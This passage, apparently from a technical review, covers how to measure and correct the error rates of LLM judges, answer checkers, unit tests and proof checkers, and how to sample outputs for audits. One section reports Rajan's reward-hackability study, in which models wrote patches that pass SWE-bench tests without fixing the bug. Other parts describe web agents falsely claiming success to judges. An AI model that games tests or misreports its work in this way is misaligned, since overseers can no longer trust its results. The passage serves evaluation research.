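Labels are expensive, and measuring a judge's error rates on one model and applying them to others would reduce the number needed. Fiedler tested this approach with the two models from the previous section, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Each judge saw a model's reasoning without its final answer letter and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration (about 430 in math and 239 in biology) and the rest for testing.

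The shared correction used labels only for Qwen's answers and applied the resulting rates to both models, as if Qwen were the current model and Gemma a new model with no labels. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in parentheses.

| Method | Math | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
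| Shared correction, labels for Qwen only | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Separate corrections, twice as many labels | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++ for each model, same number of labels as the shared correction | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In both subjects, the shared correction made the comparison worse than no correction at all. In biology, it put Gemma 33 points behind Qwen when Gemma was ahead. The judge had accepted 99% of Qwen's correct biology answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Applying Qwen's rates to Gemma meant assuming that the judge rejects almost no correct answers, so Gemma's rejected correct answers were counted as wrong. The corrected estimate of Gemma's accuracy was 24%, against a true figure of 77%. Fiedler's formula predicts an error of about −46 points from these rates, close to the actual −52. With a second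 judge, Gemma 4 31B, the biology result also had the wrong sign, at −21.8 points.

Separate corrections removed most of the bias, but the biology interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ did best overall. Its estimates showed almost no difference in math and had the right sign in biology, although the biology interval narrowly missed the true value. With twice as many labels, the estimate was +14.2 points, and the interval was narrower but also missed the true value.

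Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and checking whether the difference could be zero. In biology it clearly could not, so the check correctly flagged a problem. In math it could, but the shared correction still gave a wrong answer with high confidence, so passing the check is not enough. The check also needs labels for every model, which cancels much of the reduction in labelling that made sharing attractive.

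### Auditing what a filter keeps and discards

Correcting a score doesn't remove wrong answers from a dataset. *Who Drifted* (2026) reports that a cheap judge rated items too generously compared with a stronger judge. A simple adjustment removed the average error on new items, but it could not separate items that the judge had failed to distinguish. Likewise, the correction in the running example returns 30%, but the accepted set still contains 210 wrong answers. A developer who plans to train on that set needs to know its precision.

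Labelling a random sample of accepted outputs gives a direct estimate of the judge's precision. In the running example, about 56 of 100 outputs sampled from the 480 accepted would be correct, for an estimated precision of 56%, plus or minus 10 percentage points.

That sample of accepted outputs doesn't show how many correct outputs the judge rejected. The judge could have accepted the same 480 outputs whether it rejected 30 correct ones or 300. To estimate that number, the developer has to label some of the 520 rejected outputs as well. About 6 in 100 of those would be correct, which suggests that the judge rejected about 30 correct outputs in total.

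The second estimate is rough. If 6 of 100 sampled rejections are correct, the true share could be from about 3% to 12%, or roughly 14 to 65 lost outputs. If the accepted set contains 270 correct outputs, the TPR could then be from 81% to 95%. A developer who cares about losing rare kinds of correct answer may need to sample more rejections than acceptances.

For a good filter, the usual aim is to show that errors are rare, for example that under 5% of accepted outputs are wrong, with 95% confidence. If 5% were wrong, n random draws would all be correct with probability 0.95ⁿ. That probability is 5.1% for 58 draws and 4.8% for 59, so the smallest sample that supports the claim is 59 randomly drawn accepted outputs with no errors.

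The required sample size rises quickly for stronger claims. Showing that under 1% of outputs are wrong takes 299 outputs without an error. As a rule of thumb, if n randomly drawn outputs contain no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. These figures assume the labels are correct, but the labels also contain errors.

If one of the 59 is wrong, the claim fails. An audit that allows one error needs 93 outputs, and the developer has to choose that plan before starting. Beginning with 59 and extending to 93 after finding an error would raise the chance of a false claim from 5% to about 7.5%. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) makes the same point about confidence intervals, which are valid only for a sample size fixed in advance.

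A calibration sample with no disagreements requires similar caution. If the judge agrees with all 30 labels in a sample, its true disagreement rate could still be almost 10%, but PPI would treat the judge as perfect. Arawjo suggests adding two artificial disagreements to the sample, one in each direction, and disclosing them.

### Choosing which outputs to label

A simple random sample may contain few of the outputs that matter most. Stratified sampling divides the outputs into groups and draws a chosen number from each. This doesn't bias the estimate as long as the analysis corrects for the uneven sampling.

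Suppose the developer labels 150 accepted outputs and 50 rejected ones, and finds 84 and 3 correct, respectively. The plain average is 87/200, or 44%, which is above the true base accuracy of 30% because the sample contains too many accepted outputs. Each labeled acceptance represents 480/150 = 3.2 accepted outputs, and each labeled rejection represents 520/50 = 10.4 rejected outputs. Weighting the correct outputs by these numbers gives 84 × 3.2 + 3 × 10.4 = 300 correct outputs in 1,000, or 30%.

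These weights are one divided by each output's chance of selection. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) traces them to a 1952 statistics paper and discusses how to divide the labels among groups. Neyman allocation gives each group a share proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its labels. For right-or-wrong labels, the standard deviation is greatest when half the group is correct. In the running example, the rule assigns about 132 of 200 labels to the accepted outputs, where the labels are almost evenly split. This division is best for estimating overall accuracy, but not for finding lost correct answers.

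When the developer combines verdicts and labels, the number of human reviews each group needs also depends on how reliable the judge is in that group. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends fewer reviews where the judge predicts the human rating well. This saves the most reviews when the judge is much better on some groups than on others and the groups it handles well make up most of the data.

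Sampling equal numbers from each group makes sense when every group needs its own estimate. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) describes an audit of 15 items from each of nine models, spread evenly over the judge's possible scores. This gives weak and strong models equal coverage. The paper acknowledges that its unweighted agreement figures describe the audit sample, not the whole benchmark.

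Collecting more labels doesn't remove the bias from oversampling some responses and failing to weight them accordingly. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) shows this with conversations in which users had graded every response. The researchers oversampled responses that users had rejected and averaged the grades without weights. The bias persisted as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true values much less than 95% of the time. Deployed systems can have the same bias when people review only the conversations that drew a complaint.

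Sampling outputs on which judges disagree can find errors with fewer labels. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which most outputs that divided the judges were wrong. Suppose a second judge grades the 480 accepted outputs. It rejects 160, of which 146 are wrong, and accepts 320, of which 64 are wrong. The developer labels 80 of the outputs the second judge rejected, finding 73 wrong, and 40 of those it accepted, finding 8 wrong.

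The unweighted error rate would be 81/120, or 68%. Each disagreement in the sample represents 2 outputs and each agreement represents 8, so the weighted total is 146 + 64 = 210 wrong outputs, or 44% of the accepted set. If the developer had labeled only disagreements, they would have missed the 64 errors that both judges accepted. Such shared errors are common enough to matter. Gupta and Joshi also cite a finding that the verdicts of nine leading judges carry about as much information as two independent votes.

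More elaborate methods choose which items to label by estimated uncertainty. Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, use several predictors with different costs and request trusted labels more often where the predictions leave more uncertainty. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) tests a method that uses a model to predict which annotations are wrong. The method samples items in proportion to their predicted error but picks 10% of the labels uniformly at random, so every item has some chance of selection. The paper also tests a simpler rule that labels only the items with the lowest judge confidence. Items outside that group have no chance of selection, so weighting cannot correct for the judge's confident mistakes among them.

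## How far can the deterministic labels be trusted?

Deterministic labels contain errors, although the calculations so far have treated them as the truth. When a judge and a label disagree, the judge may be wrong, the label may be wrong, or the two may measure different properties. Web agents provide an example of each.

In one task from Lù and colleagues, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart but didn't buy it. The judge wrongly accepted the run and wrote that the agent had purchased the cereal.

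In another task, the user asked which national park was closest to the largest city in Maine. The agent answered in a full sentence that named Acadia National Park. The benchmark accepted only the park's name, so it marked this correct answer as a failure.

In the third case, success has two reasonable definitions. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, grade each run once for process, meaning how well the agent carried out the task, and once for outcome, meaning whether the user got what they wanted. An agent that finds the right product but has no password for the shop's login page passes on process and fails on outcome. If a judge grades the process and the label records the outcome, both can be correct and still disagree. The same problem arises with short answers. According to *AutoVerifier* (2026), whether two answers are equivalent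 can depend on assumptions the question leaves unstated, such as how much rounding is acceptable. A better judge or checker would not remove this kind of disagreement, so the designers have to decide which property they want.

### Answer checkers mostly reject correct answers

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tests answer checkers without human graders. It rewrites reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a period at the end, and counts any rejection as a checker error. Other rewrites change the answer on purpose, and a checker that accepts one of these has also made an error. Xin applied 43 kinds of rewrite to 4,990 answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four math checkers.

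The four checkers accepted 53.8%, 79.9%, 87.3% and 95.2% of the equivalent rewrites. The two lowest figures come from two settings of the same library, and these settings disagreed on half of the answer pairs. Most mistakes were trivial. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the wrong rejections in the setting that accepted 79.9%. The checker that accepted 87.3% never rejected an equivalent rewrite, but it crashed on or failed to parse the other 12.7%.

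These percentages are not error rates on real outputs, because models produce some kinds of rewrite more often than others. For real outputs, Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which rule-based checkers had a precision of at least 99% and a recall (another name for the TPR) of 86% to 93% on math problems. On general science questions, recall fell to between 35% and 58%. They also cite the TinyV audit, which found that 38.5% of the 226,000 answers a checker had rejected were correct. That figure is a share of the rejections, so the checker did not necessarily reject 38.5% of all correct answers.

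Answer checkers sometimes accept wrong answers. One of Xin's four checkers allows a relative error of 0.01%, so it accepts 10,001 when the reference answer is 10,000. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer it could parse when the reference was 10,000 or more. An audit that used only small numbers would have missed the problem.

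The stored answer can also be wrong, in which case even a perfect comparison gives a wrong label. Gupta and Joshi cite a sample of database-query tasks, 62% of which had annotation errors.

### Unit tests mostly accept wrong programs

As the Fibonacci example showed, a program can pass its unit tests and still fail on other inputs. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how easily this happens on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports. Rajan used a language model to write patches (changes to the code) meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug. He then ran each patch that passed, along with the project's own fix, on extra inputs and compared the results.

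When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the patches, 22.4% of the tasks had at least one patch that passed the tests but behaved differently from the official fix. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%. The rate therefore depends on the model writing the patches as well as on the tests. It also depends on what counts as wrong, since a patch can differ from the official fix and still be valid. The rates were 8.2% and 21.8% when only differences on inputs described in the bug report were counted.

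The comparison with the official fix affects the first rate. An earlier version of Rajan's paper gave that rate as 28.6%, or 14 tasks, but on three of those tasks the only passing patches turned out to be the correct fix.

These figures measure what the tests allow when a model tries to beat them. To see what ordinary agents do, Rajan examined 873 patches that had passed their tests, taken from the data used to train a coding agent called SWE-agent-LM-32B. Of these, 19.4% gave a different result from the official fix on a case described in the bug report, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong. A second model reviewer was stricter, and 10.5% were wrong according to at least one of the two. In a newer training set from NVIDIA, the rate was 2.3%. No person checked these verdicts.

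*SWE-Proof* (2026) reports a much higher figure. An automated auditor wrote new tests for patches that had passed every SWE-bench Verified test, and 26.8% of the patches failed a new test that the official fix passed. Part of the difference may come from the stricter standard, which can count a valid fix as wrong if it differs from the official one.

Tests can also reject correct programs. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, which found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had picked tasks on which models gave inconsistent results, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. Most earlier quality control looked for this kind of error. According to *RoboBugBench* (2026), the human review that created SWE-bench Verified measured only whether tests rejected valid patches, so it did not measure whether they accepted incorrect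 ones.

Adding tests to catch wrong patches can cause correct ones to be rejected. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a project that wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified. Its researchers inspected all 500 tasks and had to revise or remove new tests in 53 of them because those tests depended on details of the official patch. When Rajan had a model write extra tests, 65 of the 105 that ran properly failed on the official fix.

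Even strengthened tests pass some wrong patches. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) rechecked 30 patches that had passed both the original and the strengthened tests, and found that three were wrong. Each of the three failed on an input that the official fix handled but no test used.

### Proof checkers certify the formal statement

A proof checker such as Lean verifies that a proof proves a formal statement, but someone has to translate the original problem into that statement, and the translation can be wrong. Suppose the translator accidentally requires a number to be both less than 2 and greater than 3. No such number exists, so any conclusion about it is trivially true, and the checker correctly accepts a proof that proves nothing about the original problem.

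Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks that reported 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proven. Some statements were vacuous, which raises a model's score, and others were impossible to prove, which lowers it. Gupta and Joshi also cite a system that translates a model's answers into formal statements before proving them. Its precision was 84.5%, far below what the proof checker's reliability alone would suggest.

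### Rules and judges compared with experts

AgentRewardBench (Lù et al.) measures rules and judges against the same expert labels. It contains 1,302 runs by agents built on four language models, on 351 tasks from five existing benchmarks. The tasks include shopping, posting on forums, searching the live web and using office software. Experts reviewed the screenshots, actions and reasoning of each run. A second expert also labeled a subset of the runs, and the two experts agreed about success on 89.3% of them.

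The benchmarks' own rules had a precision of 83.8% but a recall of 55.9%, so they missed 44% of the successful runs. All twelve judges were less precise, with an overall precision of at most 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each judge accepted were failures. A common cause was that the judge relied on the agent's own account. In one run, the user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened a product in the first row and wrote that it was the right one, and the judge accepted the run.

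Newer judges have passed 70%. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested models released in 2026 as judges on 292 of these runs, from three of the five benchmarks. The judges received the text of the final page but no screenshots.

| Grader | Tested by | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks' own rules | Lù and colleagues | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o | Lù and colleagues | 69.8% | 83.1% |
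| Qwen2.5-VL | Lù and colleagues | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | Subramanian | 81.1% | 65.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | Subramanian | 89.3% | 54.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Subramanian | 88.9% | 34.8% |

The newer judges are about as precise as the rules, but they also miss many successes. The percentages work out to GPT-5.6 accepting 14 of the 200 failed runs and rejecting 32 of the 92 successful ones. The runs and inputs differ from those in the 2025 tests, so we can't tell from the table how much of the change comes from better models. Some of it comes from stricter judging. These judges return a probability of success, and Subramanian advises choosing the threshold to suit the purpose.

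The expert labels are also open to dispute. Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 finished runs that AgentRewardBench's experts had labeled as successes and considered 8 of them failures. They may define success more strictly, so some of the eight could be correct under the experts' definition. Either way, a strict judge that rejected those eight runs would have lower recall on AgentRewardBench, even though Rosset and colleagues would consider its verdicts correct.

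Some newer projects use a language model instead of experts to write the checks. *SCALECUA* (2026) compared such checks with expert labels on 160 randomly sampled runs and found that the two agreed on 82.5%.

### A perfect judge measured against imperfect labels

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 outputs are correct, and that the labels have the same recall (55.9%) and precision (83.8%) as AgentRewardBench's rules. The labels would then mark 168 of the 300 correct outputs as right, along with about 32 wrong ones, for a total of about 200. A perfect judge would accept all 300 correct outputs and no others.

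| | Label: right | Label: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly correct, judge accepts | 168 | 132 | 300 |
| Truly wrong, judge rejects | 32 | 668 | 700 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

A developer who trusts the labels counts the 132 correct outputs in the "wrong" column as false positives. The perfect judge then appears to have an FPR of 132/800 (16.5%) and a precision of 168/300 (56%), which is the true precision of the error-prone judge in the running example. The perfect judge also appears to overstate accuracy by 10 points, because the base accuracy is 20% according to the labels but is actually 30%.

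Its apparent J is 0.84 − 0.165, or about 0.68, instead of 1. If a judge's errors are independent of the label's errors once the truth is fixed, its apparent J is about 0.68 times its true J. The judge in the running example, with a true J of 0.6, would appear to have a J of about 0.4.

Labels that mark wrong programs as correct can make a perfect judge look worse than a flawed one. Suppose a test suite passes all 300 correct programs and 70 of the 700 wrong ones. A perfect judge would reject those 70 and appear to have a TPR of 300/370, or 81%. A judge that also accepted those 70 would match every label and appear perfect. Choosing a judge by its agreement with the labels can therefore favor one that shares the labels' errors.

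### Adjudicating disagreements

When a judge and a label disagree, experts can review the output to find out which is wrong. The review should be blind, so that the experts see the task, the output and the evidence but neither verdict. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), two annotators independently reviewed 200 cases this way, and their adjudicated judgments served as the reference for measuring the automatic verifier.

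Written rules help keep reviewers from changing their standard from case to case. *More Effort or a Different Model?* used seven rules, agreed on before anyone rescored a patch. Under these rules, reviewers judge whether a failing test checks something the bug report requires and whether the patch behaves like the official fix.

Blind reviewers also miss failures. Rosset and colleagues had annotators label 106 web-agent runs, then showed them the verdict and reasoning from the team's automatic verifier. The annotators changed 16.6% of their outcome judgments, nearly always from success to failure, after the verifier identified a failure they had missed. Some may have deferred to a persuasive explanation. Recording the blind judgments first, as this study did, lets readers see how much the verifier's reasoning changed the result.

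A model can do the first check of the labels when experts are scarce. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, flagged suspected label errors where their verifier disagreed with the benchmark labels. A blinded model adjudicator agreed with the verifier on 63% of the flagged runs. That is a good reason for a person to inspect those labels, but the adjudicator may make some of the same mistakes as the verifier.

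Reviewing only disagreements misses the cases where the judge and the label are wrong in the same way. The following table shows how the verdicts of the judge from the running example would compare with the rule-based labels above on the 1,000 outputs, if the judge's errors were independent of the label's errors.

| Judge and label | Outputs | Truly correct | Truly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts, label says wrong | 319 | 119 | 200 |
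| Judge rejects, label says right | 39 | 17 | 22 |
| Judge accepts, label says right | 161 | 151 | 10 |
| Judge rejects, label says wrong | 481 | 13 | 468 |

Experts who reviewed all 358 disagreements would find that 119 of the judge's 319 apparent false positives were correct outputs. They would miss 23 outputs among the 642 agreements that the judge and the label both got wrong. Counting every agreement as correct would give the judge a TPR of 94% and an FPR of 28%, when the true rates are 90% and 30%. Shared mistakes make the judge look better than it is, and they will be more common if the judge and the label tend to fail on the same outputs.

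The remedy is to send the experts a random sample of the agreements mixed in with the disagreements, and to weight the results by each group's size. If 100 sampled agreements contained no mistakes, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit on the error rate at about 3%, or roughly 19 of the 642. *Back to Basics* (2026) grouped the web-agent runs in its human audit by the verdicts of its two graders, a judge and a set of task-specific checks. The graders agreed on 90% to 96% of runs, depending on the agent, so an audit of disagreements alone would have left out most of the runs.

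### When the judge is the better measure

A judge can be the better measure when correct outputs vary too much for a rule to cover. On AssistantBench, the part of AgentRewardBench that uses the live web, the rules had a precision of 25%, while eleven of the twelve judges scored between 70% and 87.5%. On WorkArena, a set of basic tasks in office software, the rules had a precision of 100%, and only one judge matched them.

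How far the rules can be trusted also depends on what they are used for. For filtering training data, they were the best choice among the graders Lù and colleagues tested because they had the highest overall precision. For estimating how often an agent succeeds, the GPT-4o judge was somewhat closer to the experts. Its success rates differed from theirs by about 8 points on average across eleven combinations of agent and benchmark, compared with 10 for the rules. The judge mostly overestimated success, while the rules underestimated it. Neither was reliable for ranking agents. On the WebArena benchmark, both ranked the Qwen2.5-VL agent above the GPT-4o agent, but the experts put GPT-4o ahead by 9 points.

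An LLM judge is a poor substitute for running the program when a run can settle the question. Rajan asked a judge whether newly written tests would catch particular wrong patches, then ran the tests to find out. The judge was right in 31 of the 61 cases where it said yes and a run could settle the answer.

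## How often do judges accept wrong answers and reject right ones?

Published false-positive rates for LLM judges range from about 2% to more than 75%, and some judges reject nearly half of correct outputs. Much of the variation comes from the task, the model that wrote the outputs and the judge's prompt. A developer therefore can't expect a judge's published error rates to hold in a new setting.

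### Measured rates

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied an LLM judge and a rule-based checker on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition math problems. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, the judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. The checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. A typical mistake for such a checker is to reject 12/36 when the stored answer is 1/3.

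At these rates, the judge would accept about 251 of the 300 correct outputs in the running example and 235 of the 700 wrong ones, a precision of 52%. The checker would accept 269 correct outputs and no wrong ones.

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models judge feedback on code, a task with no automatic checker. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, and then all 14 judged the feedback. Human experts labeled the feedback from six of the models as valid or invalid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback, but they typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

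Overall agreement does not reveal this leniency. A judge that accepted all the feedback would agree with the experts about 92.5% of the time, because that share of the feedback was valid.

Some graders reject right answers more often than they accept wrong ones. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) tested AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model. Reward models are language models trained to score outputs instead of writing a verdict. The researchers counted an answer as accepted or rejected by comparing its score to a threshold. They took correct answers to grade-school math problems and changed the numbers in half of them. AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of the altered answers but rejected 39.2% of the correct ones.

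In the running example, those rates would give an accepted set of about 182 correct outputs and 14 wrong ones, a precision of 93%. AceMath's J is 0.59 and the MATH-500 judge's is 0.50, so the large difference in precision comes mainly from the kind of error each one makes. AceMath might do worse on real outputs, because changing a number can leave an answer that contradicts its own working, which may be easier to spot than a mistake a model makes naturally.

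The following table collects these rates with some from 2026 judges. The labels for web-agent runs and code feedback come from human experts.

| Judge | Task | Source and year | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | Web-agent runs | Subramanian, 2026 | 3% | 46% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | Web-agent runs | Subramanian, 2026 | 7% | 35% |
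| Qwen3-4B, grading its own answers | Grade-school math | Zhou, 2026 | 65% | 4% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | Grade-school math, altered answers | El Mansouri and colleagues, 2025 | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data | Grade-school math, altered answers | El Mansouri and colleagues, 2025 | 21.6% | 32.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Programs with inserted bugs | El Mansouri and colleagues, 2025 | 53% | 23.3% |
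| LLM verifier | MATH-500 | Cai and colleagues, 2025 | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| Rule checker, for comparison | MATH-500 | Cai and colleagues, 2025 | 0% | 10.4% |
| Most of 14 language models | Feedback on student code | Jain and colleagues, 2025 | Typically over 75% | Under 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Feedback on student code | Jain and colleagues, 2025 | 46.5% | 16.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback of the 14 judges, but it also rejected the most valid feedback. Making a judge's threshold stricter has a similar effect, so a low false positive rate alone doesn't show that a judge is good at distinguishing valid feedback from invalid feedback.

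Some judges also accept nearly empty responses, and Gupta and Joshi report that the rate varies widely between judges.

### Access to a trusted answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) compared LLM judges' verdicts with experts' grades of LLM answers, including answers to business and finance questions. Without a correct reference answer, the judges agreed well with the experts only on questions the judges could answer themselves. Giving the judges expert-written answers removed most of this problem.

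*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* tested language models on multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems, and found that they were often less accurate at verifying answers than at solving the same tasks. This is evidence against the assumption that checking an answer is easier than producing one, which would let a judge grade questions it can't solve.

That is worse than Chen and colleagues' simple model predicts. The model assumes that the judge compares each answer with its own, so a judge that solves 70% of four-option questions would be correct on 80% of a sample split evenly between right and wrong answers. A real judge can do worse, for example by being persuaded by a faulty argument.

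### Harder problems and stronger models

A problem's difficulty mainly affects how often a judge rejects correct answers. Zhou and colleagues used 15 language models both to write solutions and to judge them without a reference. They measured each problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it, then sorted the problems by difficulty into four equal groups.

Judges rejected a larger share of correct solutions as the problems got harder. Gupta and Joshi report a rejection rate of 0.6% for the easiest group of problems and 49.0% for the hardest. Zhou and colleagues found a likely reason in individual cases, where the judge solved the problem itself and compared its answer with the solution. The judge's own answer is more likely to be wrong on a hard problem, which makes it more likely to reject a correct solution. The share of wrong solutions that judges rejected showed no clear trend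 with difficulty.

That share depended much more on which model wrote the solution. The fall in a judge's specificity from 0.68 to 0.17, mentioned earlier, comes from this study's math problems. The judge was based on Qwen2.5-72B, and it graded solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model, and Qwen3-32B, a much stronger one.

The researchers kept only problems on which every model had produced at least one wrong solution, and drew one wrong solution per problem from each model. They did this to rule out the possibility that the drop occurred because stronger models fail on different problems, rather than because their mistakes are more convincing. Judges also had more trouble with stronger models' mistakes on general-knowledge questions and on logic puzzles written in ordinary language. The pattern remained when the judges were two models that reason at length before answering.

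The labels in this experiment were not fully deterministic. When a rule-based checker marked a solution wrong, the researchers tried other checkers and then two LLM judges that could see the reference answer. This would have corrected many of the rule-based checker's wrong rejections, but the labels may still contain some errors by those two judges.

On math problems of medium difficulty, judges' balanced accuracy (the average of the TPR and 1 − FPR) rose steadily with their own ability to solve problems, but on hard problems it leveled off at around 65%. GPT-4o had little advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B when judging solutions from a strong model. The most capable judges in the study date from 2024 and 2025, so accuracy may be higher for current models.

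Judges catch more of a weak model's mistakes, so filtering helps weak models more. On one set of fairly easy math problems, Gemma2-27B's accuracy was 10.3 percentage points higher than Gemma2-9B's. After GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the gap fell to 2.5 points.

How much judges differ also depends on the kind of mistake. Li and colleagues compared seven judges on 245 pairs of answers that at least one of the judges had got wrong. The gap between the best and worst judge was about 80 points when the flaw was an invented fact and only 14 points when it was a missing qualification.

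A judge good at catching one kind of mistake may be poor at catching another. Across the seven judges, the ranking on missing qualifications was almost the reverse of the ranking on invented facts. A separate set of 139 hard pairs, which the researchers built without looking at the judges' errors, gave a similar result. The two judges best at noticing missing qualifications were among the three worst overall. The judges were choosing between two answers, so the percentages aren't false-positive rates.

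### Examples in the judge's prompt

Developers often include a few graded examples in a judge's prompt to show how to apply the criteria. The mix of verdicts in those examples can change how lenient the judge is. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) measured this effect using Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, as a reference-based judge of answers to questions about videos.

The judge graded the same 200 answers each time, with only the four examples in its prompt changed. Two people labeled every answer without seeing the judge's verdicts, and another language model settled their disagreements. By these labels, 56.5% of the answers were acceptable. The error rates in the table were calculated from the paper's counts.

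| Verdicts in the four examples | Judge's acceptance rate | Gap (points) | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 yes, 3 no | 58.0% | +1.5 | 38% | 27% |
| 2 yes, 2 no (first set) | 55.5% | −1.0 | 46% | 37% |
| 2 yes, 2 no (second set) | 55.0% | −1.5 | 38% | 32% |
| 3 yes, 1 no | 86.0% | +29.5 | 76% | 6% |

The judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 percentage points higher than the rate in the human labels when it was given mostly-yes examples. The same examples produced a gap of 19.5 points on a second set of videos. Mostly-no examples had no matching effect in the other direction. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leaned toward "yes", so mostly-no examples only offset that tendency.

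The balanced prompts produced a small gap, but the judge was still poor. With the first balanced set, 82 of the 200 verdicts were wrong, and the wrong acceptances and wrong rejections almost canceled out. The judge's J was about 0.17 with that set and 0.18 with the mostly-yes set. The mostly-yes examples made the judge much more lenient but barely changed its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The judge made these errors even though it was given the trusted answer every time.

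The size of the effect is uncertain because the experiment used only one mostly-yes set, and its examples covered a different mix of question types from those in the other sets. With a single example in the prompt, measured accuracy was also higher, by 5 to 7 points, when the example's verdict was "yes".

### Why adding judges helps less than expected

If judges made mistakes independently, a majority vote would remove most of them. With nine independent judges at the running example's rates (a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3), a majority vote would accept 99.9% of correct outputs and only about 10% of wrong ones. If all nine made the same mistakes, the vote would be no better than a single judge.

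*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured where real judges fall between these extremes. The nine judges, which included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from seven developers. Each judge read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people.

The number of effective votes is the number of independent judges whose average vote would vary as much as the panel's. To calculate it, Kohli marked each judge as right or wrong on each of 1,000 items and measured the correlation between the errors of every pair of judges. With k judges and an average correlation of r,

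effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

Nine judges have nine effective votes if their average correlation, r, is 0, and one if r is 1. The average correlation was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Five of the nine judges provided 1.96 effective votes on average.

The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimated that it would have been right about 94% of the time if the judges had the same individual error rates but made their errors independently. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but with independent errors the expected number was less than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong about 9% of the time.

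Some of these items were hard for people too, because a third of the sample came from the items on which the 100 people disagreed most. This shared difficulty accounted for only about 7% of the gap between the panel and independent judges when Kohli allowed for three levels of human disagreement, and about 14% with ten levels. The panel also had about two effective votes on a different task, choosing the better of two chatbot responses.

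*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* attributes correlated errors to shared training data, model designs, prompts and weaknesses. Choosing judges from different developers may therefore add less variety than it appears to. Weighting the votes doesn't solve the problem either, since the standard methods Kohli tested closed at most 11% of the gap, even when they could use the correct labels.

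A panel can still be useful when nobody knows which judge is best. The nine judges averaged about 67.5%, so the majority vote was 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random. But on two other datasets the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Identifying the best judge requires labels, and a developer who has them may do better with a single well-chosen judge than with the panel.

Voting is especially weak when all the judges lean the same way. A majority vote of the 14 judges in Jain and colleagues rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting any feedback that at least four judges had rejected raised this to 30.9% while still accepting 95.5% of the valid feedback, but the researchers needed human labels to choose that threshold.

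*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favorable result for panels, with improvements of up to 15%. However, it measured whether verdicts were consistent with one another, and a panel can consistently repeat the same mistake.

### Tasks with no deterministic label

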